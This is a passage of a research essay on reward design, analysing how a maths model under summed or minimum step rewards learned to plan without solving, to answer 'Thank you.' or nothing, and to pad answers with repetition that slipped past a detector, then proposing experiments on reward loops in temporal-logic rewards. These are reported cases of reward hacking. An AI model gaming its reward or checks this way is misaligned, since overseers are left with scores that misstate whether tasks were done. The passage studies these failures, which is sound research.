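| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
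| score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| credit under the sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| credit under the minimum | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

When the step rewards are summed, this wrong solution has a positive total of 2.54. The model would have scored higher by stopping after the planning, with 0.97 + 0.75 + 0.99 = 2.71. Training therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely, and the model did learn to think about problems without solving them. It didn't need to repeat anything exactly, because planning steps reliably earned reward and it could avoid solving steps.

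With the sum, training of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, the model averaged about 30% over five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for over 200 updates. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3% for the best version, but the five scores in their table average 48.3%, the same as when they rewarded only verified answers. Training with the minimum reached the same accuracy as training with verified answers in about 30% as many updates, so the gain was mostly in speed.

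Adding steps can't raise a reward based on the lowest step score, but a model can still earn that reward without solving the problem. After 270 updates without any verified answers, the process rewards had risen while the share of correct answers had fallen sharply. The model had begun replying with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The same kind of failure appeared in every experiment that relied on process rewards alone. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the process reward model, which reads from left to right and so scores "Thank you." without seeing that no solution follows.

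The minimum probably also plays a part. It scores a solution the way the quantitative monitors of Adalat and Belardinelli score "always f". This amounts to a graded end-of-run reward for "H sound", where "sound" means that the current step contains no mistake. A reply without any reasoning satisfies this formula trivially, like the guard that stops at once.

The fix, as with the robot and the vase, is to require an achievement. Cheng and colleagues added a reward for correct final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and used only process rewards for the rest. Training stayed stable, and average accuracy across five benchmarks rose to 53.3%. Most of that rise came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy went from 60% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the other four. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a few verified answers stop the empty replies than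 that they improve mathematics in general.

Two other failures in the paper have causes other than the reward rule, though they look like responses to it. In one, the model put its whole solution into a single step. The training method compared each step's credit with the average reward per step in other solutions to the same problem, which penalised solutions with many steps even when their total reward was the same.

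In the other case, a model filled its answers with repetition, even though a correct answer earned 1 regardless of its length. The model was training on verified answers and the softened minimum, with the process rewards doubled. At update 361, some long and very repetitive answers passed the automatic check, and training reinforced the repetition along with the answer. Accuracy collapsed four updates later. Giving such answers a reward of 0 hardly helped, because the model found ways of repeating itself that the repetition detector missed. A researcher who sees an agent repeat itself therefore still has to check what the repetition earned.

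### Experiments with temporal-logic rewards

The experiments of Cheng and colleagues come closest to comparing repeated and limited reward on the same task, since the model, the problems and the step scores are the same under both rules. But using the minimum both stops the model from accumulating reward and makes a single bad step ruin a solution that the sum would have rewarded. The experiments can't separate these effects. Gao and colleagues' comparison between the sum and Delta is narrower, although Delta also changes which step gets credit for what. Neither paper tests first-achievement reward, which would reward a step only the first time it appears.

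A direct test would use a formula whose truth anyone can check. Several papers have trained agents on such formulas. They don't report loops, but their designs could hardly have revealed any.

Agents often can't collect a reward again because the episode ends at the first success, as in the restraining-bolt experiment with Breakout. Adalat and Belardinelli's Boolean monitor for the two-part pendulum gives a reward of 10 at every step once the pendulum has reached a given height, minus 1 per step to encourage speed. In this environment, however, reaching that height ends the episode, so the agent can collect the 10 only once.

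Adalat and Belardinelli judge task completion at the last step of an episode. For the cart with the pole, they reward "eventually always at the goal position", which simplifies to being at the goal position now when the history is still growing. This is a recurring formula, so the cart could leave and return. A cart that moved in and out of the goal position throughout the episode, and was there at the end, would get the same completion score as one that had stayed. The success rates that Olivieri and colleagues report for their car have the same limitation.

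*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) reports the total reward that agents collected during training. The agents had to visit certain items on a map, sometimes in a fixed order and sometimes while avoiding others, and had to infer the reward machine from experience. They generally collected more reward than agents with an ordinary neural-network memory. These totals would include any repeated rewards but don't distinguish them from other rewards. An agent with a total of 10 in an episode may have satisfied a formula once and stayed put for ten steps, or satisfied it on ten separate occasions.

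The choice of formulas also makes loops unlikely. "Visit these items", "visit them in this order" and the car's chain of "eventually" conditions are all persistent, and the avoidance rules can only turn from true to false. The cart's formula is recurring, but it gives reward at every step, so the cart gains nothing by leaving the rewarded state. None of these experiments combined a recurring formula with reward on entry, which is where the theory predicts loops.

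The two-state process would be enough for such an experiment, and so would Boat Race, which comes from the same suite as three of the gridworlds that Adalat and Belardinelli use. One group of agents would earn r at every step where p holds, another each time p becomes true, and a third only the first time p becomes true. All the agents would get the same tracker bits, and the runs would continue after the first success. The experimenter would count how often p turns from false to true in each run. In the two-state process, only the second group would have a reason to loop, so any looping in the third group would come from the learner, not the reward.
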